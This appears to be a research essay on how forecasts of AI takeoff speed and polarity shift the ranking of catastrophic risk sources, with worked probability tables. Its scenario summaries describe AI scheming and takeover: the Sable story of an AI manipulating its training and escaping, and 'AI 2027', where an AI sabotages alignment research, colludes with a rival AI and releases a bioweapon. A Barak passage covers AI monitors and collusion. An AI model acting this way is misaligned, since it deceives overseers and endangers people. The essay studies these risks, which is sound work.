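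The plans differ in more than takeoff speed, so the 7% and 75% can't be used as the takeover risks in a slow and a fast takeoff. Under Plan A, takeoff is slow because governments control it, and they also invest heavily in safety. If takeoff were slow only because chips were scarce, companies might ignore the problem for those ten years, and the risk could be much higher than 7%. Plans B and C also assume that somebody is far enough ahead of their rivals to slow down, which is partly a claim about polarity.

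Greenblatt thinks work should mainly go towards improving Plans C and D, which gives the staff and leaders of AI companies a central role. Plan E is more dangerous, but almost nobody does safety work under it, so the task there is to create political will. The best place to work therefore depends on how risky each plan is, how likely it is, and how much anyone can change it.

### Adding the missing sources to Greenblatt's plans

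The plans' estimates cover only misalignment, so they don't show how misalignment's share of total risk changes between plans. As with Gan's model, the simplest fix is to add the same amount of risk from other sources to each plan. If we assume 10 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration, misalignment's share is 41% under Plan A (7 / 17) and 88% under Plan E (75 / 85).

A constant 10 points is a strong assumption because it implies that futures without an AI takeover go wrong more often under plans with a higher takeover risk. Under Plan A, 93% of futures avoid a takeover, and about one in nine of those would have to go wrong in another way. Under Plan E, only 25% avoid a takeover, and two in five of those would have to go wrong. Someone might believe this, since a society that neglects alignment probably neglects biosecurity too. Another person might instead apply the same 10%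 chance to the futures without a takeover under every plan.

Other risks could also be larger under Plan A, because ten years is a long time. Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists his forecasts in *My AI Opinions*. For a 30-year pause in AI development, he gives a 5% chance each to humanity destroying itself with bioweapons, with nuclear weapons and through social decline, though he calls these numbers fake. At that rate, ten years would add about 5 percentage points to a forecast of AI risk, if the reader counts such disasters in it at all.

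| Assumption about other sources | Misalignment share, Plan A | Misalignment share, Plan E |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points under both plans | 41% | 88% |
| 10% of the futures without a takeover | 43% | 97% |
| 15 points under Plan A, 10 under Plan E | 32% | 88% |

Under all three assumptions, misalignment is the larger part of the risk in Plan E and the smaller part in Plan A. It would be the larger part in Plan A too only if the other sources added less than 7 points there. The commenter who replied to Christiano attributed about 7 points to misuse.

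### Barak's "hot mess"

Christiano and the commenter could add up their numbers because they treated takeover and the other disasters as separate events. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, doubts that a real disaster would have one main cause. Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, describes five families of bad outcomes and says that they can overlap:

- **Catastrophic misuse**, especially cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.
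- **Catastrophic misalignment**, in which AI disempowers people or causes mass harm.
- **Concentration of power** among a few people in countries that are now democracies.
- **A geopolitical shift** that gives authoritarian countries power over democratic ones.
- **A "hot mess"**, in which many factors combine and no single event or cause explains the result.

Barak guesses that the hot mess is the most likely of the five if the transition to AGI goes very badly. He gives no probability for it and does not rank the other four. His threshold for "very badly" is also lower than existential catastrophe, since it includes outcomes that are very bad only for the United States.

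His positive argument starts from the First World War, when structural conditions and one trigger produced a four-year global conflict that nobody who entered it had intended. AI could similarly quickly bring radical economic, social and political changes. Several of the other problems might then occur in milder forms, such as safety incidents that frighten people without killing many, or inequality that damages trust without ending democracy. Governments could also swing between rushing AI into use and restricting it, and end up with autonomous weapons but no self-driving cars.

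He also has reasons to doubt that one cause would be enough. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because cheap programming makes it easier to fix bugs and even small organisations could afford round-the-clock protection. He is less sure about bioweapons. He thinks voters in a democracy would not tolerate a permanent underclass, but he considers the danger of authoritarian government very real. He worries most about concentration of power, though it is not quite the outcome he considers most likely.

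### Why takeoff speed matters to Barak's guess

The risk from misalignment depends heavily on whether AI capabilities jump suddenly. Barak compares two scenarios. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable manipulates its own training, escapes, and releases a virus so that people will give it computing power to find a cure. In the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027", each AI model helps build and align the next, until a misaligned one secretly makes its successor worse. Barak finds the second scenario much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump, but he still considers it unlikely and expects warning signs along the way.

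Barak bases this partly on how current models fail. They may satisfy the letter of a request and miss its point, or break common-sense rules to finish a task, but they generally do not pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal. He calls this "bounded misalignment". As long as it lasts, developers can use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because the systems share no secret goal and so have no reason to collude. More monitoring then catches more failures, which it would not do if all the monitors were colluding.

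Barak admits that scheming could appear as capabilities grow. Once AI systems do much of AI research, he expects misalignment to either increase or decrease from one generation to the next, because staying level would require an unlikely balance. He is optimistic that investment can make it decrease.

His guess about the hot mess assumes a fairly gradual takeoff, because job losses, a political backlash and an arms race take years to build on one another. Monitoring is also most useful when dangerous behaviour appears in weak systems before strong ones. In a sudden takeoff, causes would have less time to combine and there would be fewer warnings, so misalignment alone would be a better guess.

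### Where a catastrophe with many causes belongs

Barak outlines one way a hot mess could end in disaster. People blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and restricts new models to AI laboratories and national security. Rumours spread about what these hidden models can do, helped by one or two cases in which they acted in the outside world without permission. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side decides to strike first while it has an advantage.

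An author who needs exclusive categories could file this story almost anywhere.

| Rule | Risk source |
|---|---|
| Use the immediate cause | War |
| Use the first deliberate attack | Misuse |
| Use the underlying conditions | Structural risk |
| Count every source that contributed | War, misuse, structural risk and misalignment |
| Give combinations their own category | Hot mess |

The last rule fits the story best, but Barak's category is broader than combinations. He describes it as a mixture of "none of the above" and "all of the above", so it also includes causes that nobody has listed. Unlisted causes are a reason to look for new dangers, while combinations are a reason to work on known ones. *Varieties of doom* similarly criticizes single estimates of doom for conflating several concepts whose parts are all entangled.

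The hot mess ranks first among five exclusive families, so its probability could be anywhere from just over 20% to nearly 100%. The language models' choices of a primary cause also give little information about how probable that cause is.

Clarke's objection to setting priorities by shares applies here too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hot mess has 40% and misalignment on its own has 15%. Solving alignment completely would prevent at least the 15%, and it would prevent the full 55% if every hot mess required misalignment. Barak expects better safety to make the whole period more stable, which suggests a figure above 15%, but a disaster made of many small failures could still happen without one of them.

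### Forecasts that come close to both splits

Two forecasters come close to supplying the whole calculation. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gives humanity only about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI and divides the other 85% in two:

- **Early loss of control (35%):** people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems, and this leads to extinction. Most of this probability, 28 points, falls before 2030.
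- **Industrial dehumanisation (50%):** people keep control at first but gradually hand the economy over to machines, until pollution, resource depletion or war kills everyone. Most of this, 40 points, falls between 2030 and 2040.

Critch describes the second process as multipolar and gradual. It also differs from misalignment because the AI systems may be obedient. He expects 1% to 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity and to gain power by going along with it. Better control over AI would not stop them. In most taxonomies, this would count as structural risk, with some misuse.

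The two parts do not overlap, because Critch classifies each extinction by the point when people can no longer prevent it. If an AI system escapes human control and then builds an economy without people, he counts that as loss of control. This rule is clearer than most, but it would be hard to apply to Barak's story, which has no obvious point of no return.

Early loss of control accounts for 35 points of the 85% total risk, a 41% share, and industrial dehumanisation for the other 50 points, a 59% share. These shares are a poor guide to how much removing one danger would reduce total risk, because people have to survive the early danger to face the later one. People get past early loss of control in 65% of futures, and 77% of those futures still end in extinction. If nobody ever lost control of an early system and that 77% stayed the same, total risk would fall by only 8 points, from 85%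 to 77%.

Critch's forecast, like the options in the 2021 expert survey, combines a risk source with a scenario, so it doesn't show how often a gradual, multipolar takeoff would end in misuse or in a takeover by misaligned AI. One reader doubted that the slow process would have time to finish, because technology advanced enough to replace human industry would also let someone kill everyone quickly. Critch agreed that loss of control was the more likely cause of any extinction complete by 2035, but his forecast runs to 2050.

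Alexander gives probabilities for both takeoff scenarios and risk sources but does not connect them. He estimates a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance of some other permanent harm, such as a regime with abhorrent values, a nuclear war or partly misaligned AI. That adds 24 percentage points (80% × 30%), for a total of 44%. Hostile AI accounts for 45% of that total, and misalignment as a whole accounts for more, because the 24 points include harm from partly misaligned AI.

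He gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs to clearly surpassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He also thinks the chance of doom is 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that has years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. The table below is based on an invented assumption that a short gap between those two levels of AI has the same effect as a rushed team, but it keeps his 20% average and his 30% chance of other harm.

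| Time from AGI to superhuman AI | Probability | Hostile AI | Other permanent harm | Share from hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under four years | 50% | 30% | 21% | 59% |
| Four years or more | 50% | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Both together | 100% | 20% | 24% | 45% |

With these numbers, hostile AI is the larger danger if the gap is short and by far the smaller if it is long. Alexander's published figures are consistent with this table, but they are equally consistent with the length of the gap making no difference.

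He does reason explicitly about one scenario, in which the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before humanity loses the ability to stop AI. He gives this a 40% chance. His estimate of doom was already 20% before he considered a pause realistic, so multiplying it by the remaining 60% would lower it to 12%. He left it at about 20% because he thinks a pause mostly delays the danger and is more likely in worlds that were already safer, with slower progress and more warnings. Futures without a pause are then more dangerous than average, so multiplying 20% by 60% understates their risk.

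## Takeoff forecasts as a source of scenario weights

Alexander's even odds on a gap of under four years are one person's judgement. Other forecasters have modelled how AI speeds up its own development, which gives a probability for each takeoff speed. These probabilities need adjusting before they can serve as scenario weights, because the models use different start and end points for takeoff and leave out polarity. The models also forecast takeoff without assuming a catastrophe, so Bayes' rule is needed to condition their probabilities on one.

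### Davidson's compute-based model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. His measure also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks.

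The model treats takeoff as a distance that AI developers cover at a certain speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" that it takes to train the 100% system, where effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much as for the 20% system, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. Three feedback loops affect the speed:

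- **Software:** AI automates research on algorithms, so the same chips train better AI.
- **Hardware:** AI automates research on chips, so each dollar buys more computation.
- **Spending:** AI raises economic output, which leaves more money for training runs.

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about 5 years if AI helps. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, the median takeoff was about 3 years.

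He then adjusted the results for what the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in capability and delays in putting AI to use. His final probabilities are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

| Length of takeoff | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | 3% or less |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

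Davidson gave about a 10% chance that takeoff across the whole economy would last more than 20 years. Takeoff is slower in the last column because he expected AI research to be easier to automate than most work. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it can probably do much more than 20% of AI research, so the takeoff period measured by AI research started some time earlier.

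The forecast is sensitive to how hard AGI is to train. If the median training requirement were 100,000 times lower, Davidson's chance of a takeoff under one year would rise from 25% to 40%. Reaching a lower requirement takes a smaller increase in training compute, and companies could achieve much of that increase quickly by devoting a larger fraction of the world's chips to one training run. They can no longer do this once they already use most of the chips.

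Davidson's AGI timelines are out of date. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. With newer data, his model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of around 2040. Since early AGI and fast takeoff tend to go together in his model, his 2023 probabilities for fast takeoff may also be too low for someone who accepts the newer dates.

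### The AI Futures Model

The newer model follows a single AI project through three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace the project's entire coding staff.
2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all the project's human researchers obsolete.
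3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI improves itself without human help. It first matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone that the modellers call top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. It then becomes superintelligent, which means that its lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

Takeoff is the progress from the automated coder to superintelligence. Its speed depends mainly on research taste, because faster coding helps less and less once a project runs short of computing power for experiments.

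Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, explains when a takeoff accelerates in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. Suppose each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AI's research taste enough to multiply research effort by 10ᴹ, and the next requires 10ᵝ times as much accumulated research. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. For example, if each gain makes research 20 times as productive and the next gain requires 10 times as much research, it arrives in half the time. With only a fivefold increase in productivity, it would take twice as long, unless something else sped it up.

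With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, research taste alone produced this acceleration in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the one before. A takeoff can still be fairly quick even when doublings slow down this way, because computing power keeps growing.

The model gave a 26% chance of a takeoff under one year and a 43% chance of one under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. In the interview, he gave a median of two years and about a 20% chance of more than ten. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario "AI 2027", made similar adjustments and had a median of 1.5 years.

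### Arrival dates and takeoff speed in the 2026 updates

A takeoff forecast can change in its start date or in its length. Only a change in length directly changes the weight on fast takeoff, although a single piece of evidence can affect both. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, "AI 2027", in which takeoff starts and finishes within 2027. At 65% of that pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting later and lasting about 50% longer. With a one-year cut-off, it would count as slow instead of fast.

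The group's three later updates were mostly about arrival.

| Update | Arrival dates | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Median for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland). TED-AI moves about 1.5 years earlier. | Little sign of change |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Somewhat slower in the model |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. Chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 35–65%. | No clear change from these figures |

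*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the April update, which responded to faster progress in AI coding. The medians for the automated coder and TED-AI moved by similar amounts, which suggests that the time between the two milestones stayed about the same. This is only a rough check, because the gap between two medians can differ greatly from the median gap. In Lifland's earlier forecast, the two medians were three years apart, but the median time from one milestone to the other was only 1.25 years.

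*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two ways to predict coding automation, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. It also changed the takeoff part of the model to include the time needed to retrain AI after each improvement in software. This second change made very fast takeoffs less likely, even as the predicted arrival dates moved slightly closer.

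The November update followed an investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

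The resulting forecast of TED-AI implies at least a 35–65% chance that the step from the superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI takes less than 14 months. The superhuman AI researcher did not yet exist on 10 November 2026, so the step must be that short if TED-AI arrives before 2028. The new dates fit Lifland's earlier view of takeoff speed, which was that TED-AI would probably come within 15 months of the automated coder, a milestone that precedes the superhuman AI researcher.

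Evidence that automation is coming early would still be an indirect reason to put more weight on fast takeoff, if the December model is right that the two are linked. In 17% of that model's simulations, research taste accelerated progress at least as strongly as in the group's original "AI 2027" model. The figure was 35% among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo was unsure about the link when the group published the model. He thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because so much computing power would have built up by then.

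In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence is only about automating AI research. The step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI could still be slow, for instance because AI needs data from other fields. If so, the new evidence could even imply a longer takeoff, because it would make the expected start earlier without changing the expected end.

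Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the forecasters about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. He puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50% but expects much more general AI to follow quickly once one exists. His objection hardly affects the weight on fast takeoff, whereas Tadepalli's could lower it a great deal.

### Converting between definitions of takeoff

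All the forecasts below give the chance of a takeoff that lasts less than about a year, but they measure different periods.

| Forecast | Start | End | Chance of less than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, whole economy | AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can automate 100% | 25% |
| Davidson, AI research | AI can automate 20% of research tasks | AI can automate 100% | 10% |
| Davidson, after AGI | AGI | Superintelligence | More than 50% |
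| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% |
| 2023 scenario tree | AGI | Superintelligence | 42%, given a catastrophe |

The start and end in the last row are an inference. The range of 1 to 12 months that Putera and colleagues took from Davidson fits his estimate that the period after AGI would probably last under a year, but it doesn't fit his 25% or 10% forecasts. Putting the 25% into the tree would mean using a forecast for a period that ends just as the tree's takeoff begins.

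Lifland's 30% needs converting too, because his clock starts earlier than the tree's. The calculation has four steps:

1. Lifland's chance of reaching superintelligence after the automated coder is 30% within one year, 50% within two and 60% within three.
2. The milestone closest to the tree's AGI is TED-AI, which in his median case comes 1.25 years after the automated coder.
3. If that gap is always 1.25 years, a takeoff of under one year from AGI is the same as one of under 2.25 years from the automated coder.
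4. A straight line between 50% at two years and 60% at three gives about 53% at 2.25 years.

The fixed gap is the weakest assumption, since a project that improves quickly after AGI probably improved quickly before it. If TED-AI instead always comes 62.5% of the way through takeoff (1.25 years divided by the two-year median), a year from AGI to superintelligence corresponds to a 2.67-year takeoff, and the probability is about 57%. The tree's AGI only has to match human professionals, so it would arrive somewhat before TED-AI. If it came one year after the automated coder, the fixed-gap method would give 50%.

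The converted figure is therefore between 50% and 57%. Using it would raise the tree's weight on fast takeoff from 42%, whereas using the unconverted 30% would lower it. Bayes' rule would raise the weight further if fast takeoffs are more dangerous than slow ones.

A deliberate slowdown would bring the probability of fast takeoff back down. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its December forecasts were less clear about whether they assumed this. If the 53% assumes no slowdown, and a reader puts the chance of a slowdown at 25% and assumes it would always make takeoff last more than a year, the probability of fast takeoff falls to 40% (75% × 53%). The 25% is invented, but a scenario weight has to include an estimate like it because the weight also covers futures in which governments or companies intervene.

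Takeoff definitions based on AI's impact are harder to convert into scenario weights. Davidson distinguished how quickly AI's abilities grow from how quickly its impact grows. He expected aligned AI to take about ten years to go from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to use in more than 95%, because regulation, habit and caution would slow adoption. Misaligned AI could have a sudden impact by seizing power without waiting for anyone to adopt it. Takeoff measured by impact would then look fast partly because the AI was misaligned, so misalignment would by definition account for a large share of the risk in "fast" scenarios, even if the growth of AI's abilities had no effect on misalignment.

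### Evidence on polarity

Neither model forecasts how many powerful projects there will be. Davidson's model simulates the world's largest training run, and the AI Futures Model simulates one leading project. An author who wants weights for unipolar and multipolar scenarios has to get them from another source.

"AI 2027" puts one American company, OpenBrain, well ahead of its rivals. Lifland told AXRP that the team began writing in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to have such a lead, and that changing the story later would have been too much work. He now thinks a close race is more likely, since no company has most of the computing power. Kokotajlo also wrote in December 2025 that he did not expect any company to lead by as much as OpenBrain does.

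Public evidence supports forecasts of a close race. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the top two public models were roughly tied. Theft could also keep the race close internationally. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself.

A tie now is still weak evidence for a multipolar outcome. It compares only models that companies have released, and a company could be months ahead with one that it keeps to itself. Small leads may also grow during takeoff. Lifland gives three ways this could happen:

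- A lead of two months covers a much wider range of abilities when progress is fast.
- Better AI makes each chip more valuable to its owner, so the leader could afford to buy chips from its rivals.
- The government might favour one company, which could then crush competitors whose AI is nearly as good.

Lifland is unsure how strong these effects are. The first two are stronger when takeoff is fast, so the current tie is a better reason to lower the unipolar weight in slow scenarios than in fast ones.

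### The two endings of "AI 2027"

Even an accurate weight for fast takeoff wouldn't determine what goes wrong. In "AI 2027", a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI that automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by December. China has stolen one of the company's models and is only months behind. Staff then find signs that their AI is sabotaging alignment research, and someone leaks the evidence to the press. The story has two endings, depending on whether a committee of company and government officials votes to slow down.

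- **Race:** The committee carries on. The misaligned AI builds a successor that serves its own goals, and companies and the government come to rely on it because it is so useful. It makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned, while factories and robots multiply. In 2030, once it no longer needs people, it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.
- **Slowdown:** The company takes a little longer and switches to a safer way of developing AI. The American AI turns out to be aligned, though nobody has time to be sure of it. It makes a similar deal with China's AI, which is misaligned in this ending too.

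The second ending avoids a takeover but concentrates power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, power goes by default to a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch. The group is too divided to be a crushing dictatorship, but the post still calls its rule "technofeudalism".

Both endings belong to the same fast-takeoff scenario, so the difference between them appears in the conditional shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of such takeoffs end like the first story and 30% like the second. The takeoff forecast stays the same whether or not rule by the small group is permanent and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, but misalignment's share of the risk in this scenario is 70% if it counts and 100% if it doesn't.

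Polarity is just as hard to assign. OpenBrain's lead makes the scenario look unipolar, but each ending includes a deal in which American and Chinese AI create a joint AI that pursues a mixture of their goals. Lifland told AXRP that the joint AI is technically one AI but may work as if there were two. An author could reasonably classify the scenario as either unipolar or multipolar.

The writers thought the race ending was more likely, but they had no model of alignment comparable to their model of takeoff. They discussed which goals an AI might develop and chose a plausible story. They also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but could not make the politics realistic. Lifland has since worked on a very simple model in which the chance of alignment depends on how much computing power a company devotes to it and how well the company's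 leaders make decisions. He thinks the hard part is estimating how training shapes an AI's goals, which he does not yet know how to do.

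## How rankings respond to changes in scenario weights

A new takeoff forecast changes the ranking of risk sources only if it moves a scenario weight past the point where two sources swap places. Finding that point requires probabilities for the scenarios and for the sources within each scenario, and few of the published cases give both.

| Case | What it takes as given | Scenarios it weights | Sources it ranks |
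|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | A path to a dominant superintelligence | None | None |
| Martin | Gradual progress and mostly obedient AI | None | 13 misuse scenarios |
| MTAIR | Nothing about takeoff | Speed and polarity, but few numbers | Kinds of catastrophe, without numbers |
| Carlsmith | The period up to 2070 | None | Misalignment only |
| Clarke and colleagues | An existential catastrophe due to AI | None separately | Three kinds of takeover, war, misuse, other |
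| Putera and colleagues | A catastrophe, and AGI by 2070 | Competition, speed, polarity, alignment | Loss of control, everything else |
| Greenblatt | A level of political will | Five plans, without weights | Misalignment only |
| Barak | A transition to AGI that goes very badly | None | Five families, of which he picks the likeliest |
| Critch | Nothing about takeoff | None separately | Early loss of control, industrial dehumanisation |
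| Alexander | Nothing about takeoff | Speed, with no link to the sources | Hostile AI, other permanent harm |
| Davidson | AGI by 2100 | Speed | None |
| AI Futures Model | One leading AI project | Speed | None |

Only the 2023 tree by Putera and colleagues has numbers for both takeoff scenarios and AI risk sources and connects them, so it is the best case for testing how rankings respond to changes in scenario weights. The method is easier to follow with two scenarios.

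### The break-even weight

In the invented two-scenario example, misalignment causes 80% of the catastrophes in a fast takeoff and 40% of those in a slow one, and misuse causes the rest. Misalignment therefore leads by 60 percentage points if takeoff is fast and trails by 20 if it is slow. If w is the weight on fast takeoff given a catastrophe, misalignment's overall lead is

60w − 20(1 − w)

The two sources rank equally when w, the weight on fast takeoffs, is at its break-even value of 25%. In general, if one source leads by A in fast takeoffs and the other leads by B in slow takeoffs, the break-even weight is B / (A + B).

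The 25% weight on fast takeoff is conditional on a catastrophe, so comparing it with a takeoff forecast requires a conversion. A weight of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Fast takeoff is four times as dangerous as slow takeoff here, so the forecast odds are a quarter of that, 1 to 12, or about 8%. Misalignment accounts for at least half the risk unless the forecast probability of fast takeoff falls below about 8%.

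Since the forecast in the example is 30%, the ranking would stay the same even if the takeoff forecast changed a lot. It would be less secure if the two takeoff speeds were closer in danger. The break-even forecast is 14% if fast takeoff is only twice as dangerous, and 25% if both speeds are equally dangerous.

Forecasters can get the ranking backwards if they don't convert a scenario's probability into its weight given a catastrophe. For example, a forecaster who gives fast takeoff a 20% probability and compares that directly with the 25% threshold would rank misuse first. But the 20% probability converts to a 50% weight, which gives misalignment a 60% share and puts it first.

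The same calculation works on the individual forecasts once a reader fills in what they leave out. If Greenblatt's Plan A (strong international cooperation) and Plan E (almost no safety work) were the only two scenarios, misalignment would rank first overall as long as Plan E's probability exceeded a threshold between 3% and 11%, depending on which of the three invented allowances for other risks is used. Even someone fairly optimistic about political will would probably give Plan E a higher probability than that.

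Alexander's forecast is much closer to its break-even point. The invented split puts the risk from hostile AI at 30% if the gap between AGI and superhuman AI is short and 10% if it is long. Alexander gives a short gap even odds, and under this split hostile AI would overtake other permanent harm if that probability rose above 65%. A forecaster could easily move from 50% to 65% after a year of surprising progress.

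### When the weights cannot change the ranking

If the same source ranks first in every scenario, it ranks first overall whatever the weights are. Its overall lead over any other source is a weighted average of its leads in each scenario, which are all positive.

The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* doesn't give misalignment's share at each takeoff speed, but its respondents' average answers can still be used to test whether the ranking depends on the scenario weights. Leaving out "other", misalignment leads at both speeds if all or half of the war and misuse catastrophes happen in slow takeoffs. The weights matter only if nearly all of them happen in fast takeoffs. If all of them do, war and misuse together overtake misalignment when fast takeoff accounts for more than 81% of catastrophes.

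With three or more sources, the overall leader may not lead in any scenario. Here is an invented case:

| Scenario | Misalignment | Conflict | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Slow takeoff | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Conflict has the largest overall share whenever the weight on fast takeoff given a catastrophe is between 25% and 75%. An author who reported only the top source for each speed would omit conflict. This could also happen with real estimates, since war is plausible at many takeoff speeds, while misalignment and misuse each seem most likely at a particular speed.

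Whether one risk source leads in every scenario also depends on how finely the author divides the scenarios. In the four-scenario version of the first example, misalignment causes 80% of catastrophes in fast takeoffs as a whole but only 35% in fast, multipolar ones. Misalignment's lead in fast takeoffs therefore depends partly on how likely those takeoffs are to be multipolar.

### Changing speed and polarity together

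In a post on scenario planning, the research organisation Convergence Analysis explains why it helps to analyse variables together. A person might prefer AGI in about 20 years to AGI in about 5, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But if alignment is easy, they shouldn't necessarily prefer the later date, because AGI might then be good to have sooner.

Testing every combination of variables is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law in which Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations and mostly examined one variable at a time. Kilian and colleagues had more than 15 million, which they reduced to four scenarios using an expert survey and a computational method. Two takeoff speeds and two kinds of polarity make only four combinations, so there is little reason to test speed and polarity separately.

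The table below shows how the rankings respond to changes in scenario weights in the invented four-scenario example. A closer race lowers the chance of a unipolar outcome from 75% to 50% after a fast takeoff and from 25% to 15% after a slow one. Each scenario's catastrophe risk and misalignment share stay the same.

| Change | Misalignment share | Larger source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | Misalignment |
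| Fast takeoff falls from 30% to 15% | 57% | Misalignment |
| Closer race | 57% | Misalignment |
| Both changes | 48% | Misuse |

Testing each change alone makes the ranking look robust, but both could easily happen together, because slower progress would give rivals more time to catch up. The closer race also raises the break-even forecast for fast takeoff from 8% to about 18%, so a break-even weight for speed is valid only for a particular view of polarity.

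### Misaligned and aligned AI in the 2023 tree

In *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, Putera and colleagues estimate the probability of misaligned AI, given a catastrophe, for each of eight combinations of competition, speed and polarity. A reader can therefore set one variable to either extreme without changing the other inputs.

| Variable | Lowest share with misaligned AI | Highest share with misaligned AI |
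|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | 59% (always slow) | 71% (always fast) |
| Polarity | 61% (always unipolar) | 67% (always multipolar) |
| Competition | 57% (always mild) | 69% (always intense) |
| All three | 50% (mild, slow, unipolar) | 80% (intense, fast, multipolar) |

The original figure is 64%. No choice of weights brings it below 50%, because misaligned AI is at least as common as aligned AI in all eight combinations. Takeoff speed and competition each affect the figure about twice as much as polarity does.

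The effect of polarity is also the most disputed, since Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that multipolar outcomes tend to be safer. If Putera and colleagues have the effect backwards, swapping the unipolar and multipolar figures at each speed and level of competition would correct it. This raises the share with misaligned AI only from 63.9% to 64.2%, because the tree is evenly divided between unipolar and multipolar outcomes. The dispute matters more to someone who expects one kind of outcome, since evidence of a close race raises the share in the original tree and lowers it in the swapped one.

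### Loss of control and everything else

The tree's main comparison is far more sensitive to the scenario weights. Loss of control accounts for 35% of all catastrophes but 49% of the unrecoverable ones, because about 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes are unrecoverable, compared with 35% of the others.

With those two rates fixed, the sources are equal when loss of control makes up L of all catastrophes:

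L × 63% = (1 − L) × 35%

With the unrounded rates, L is just over 36%, so an increase of about one percentage point, from 35%, is enough to put loss of control first. Loss of control would also rank first if its unrecoverable fraction rose from 63% to 66%, or if the figure for other catastrophes fell from 35% to below 34%.

Nobody can estimate these quantities to within a point or two. The 35% combines sixteen judgements about events nobody has seen, so an error of 5 points in either direction would be modest. An error of that size would put the share of existential risk from loss of control anywhere from 43% to 54%.

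Putera and colleagues claim that their main conclusion would still hold if irrecoverability were above 95%, but they don't specify which catastrophes this applies to, and the ranking depends on that. They present it as a change to a figure that "tops out at 80%", so they may have meant only the worst branch.

| Assumption | Loss of control that is unrecoverable | Other catastrophes that are unrecoverable | Loss of control's share of existential risk |
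|---|---|---|---|
| Published averages | 63% | 35% | 49% |
| Scale up loss of control until its worst branch reaches 95% | 75% | 35% | 53% |
| 95% for all loss of control | 95% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% for every catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 35% |

When every catastrophe is equally hard to recover from, loss of control keeps its 35% share of all catastrophes. Pessimism about recovery therefore raises its share only if that pessimism applies mainly to loss of control.

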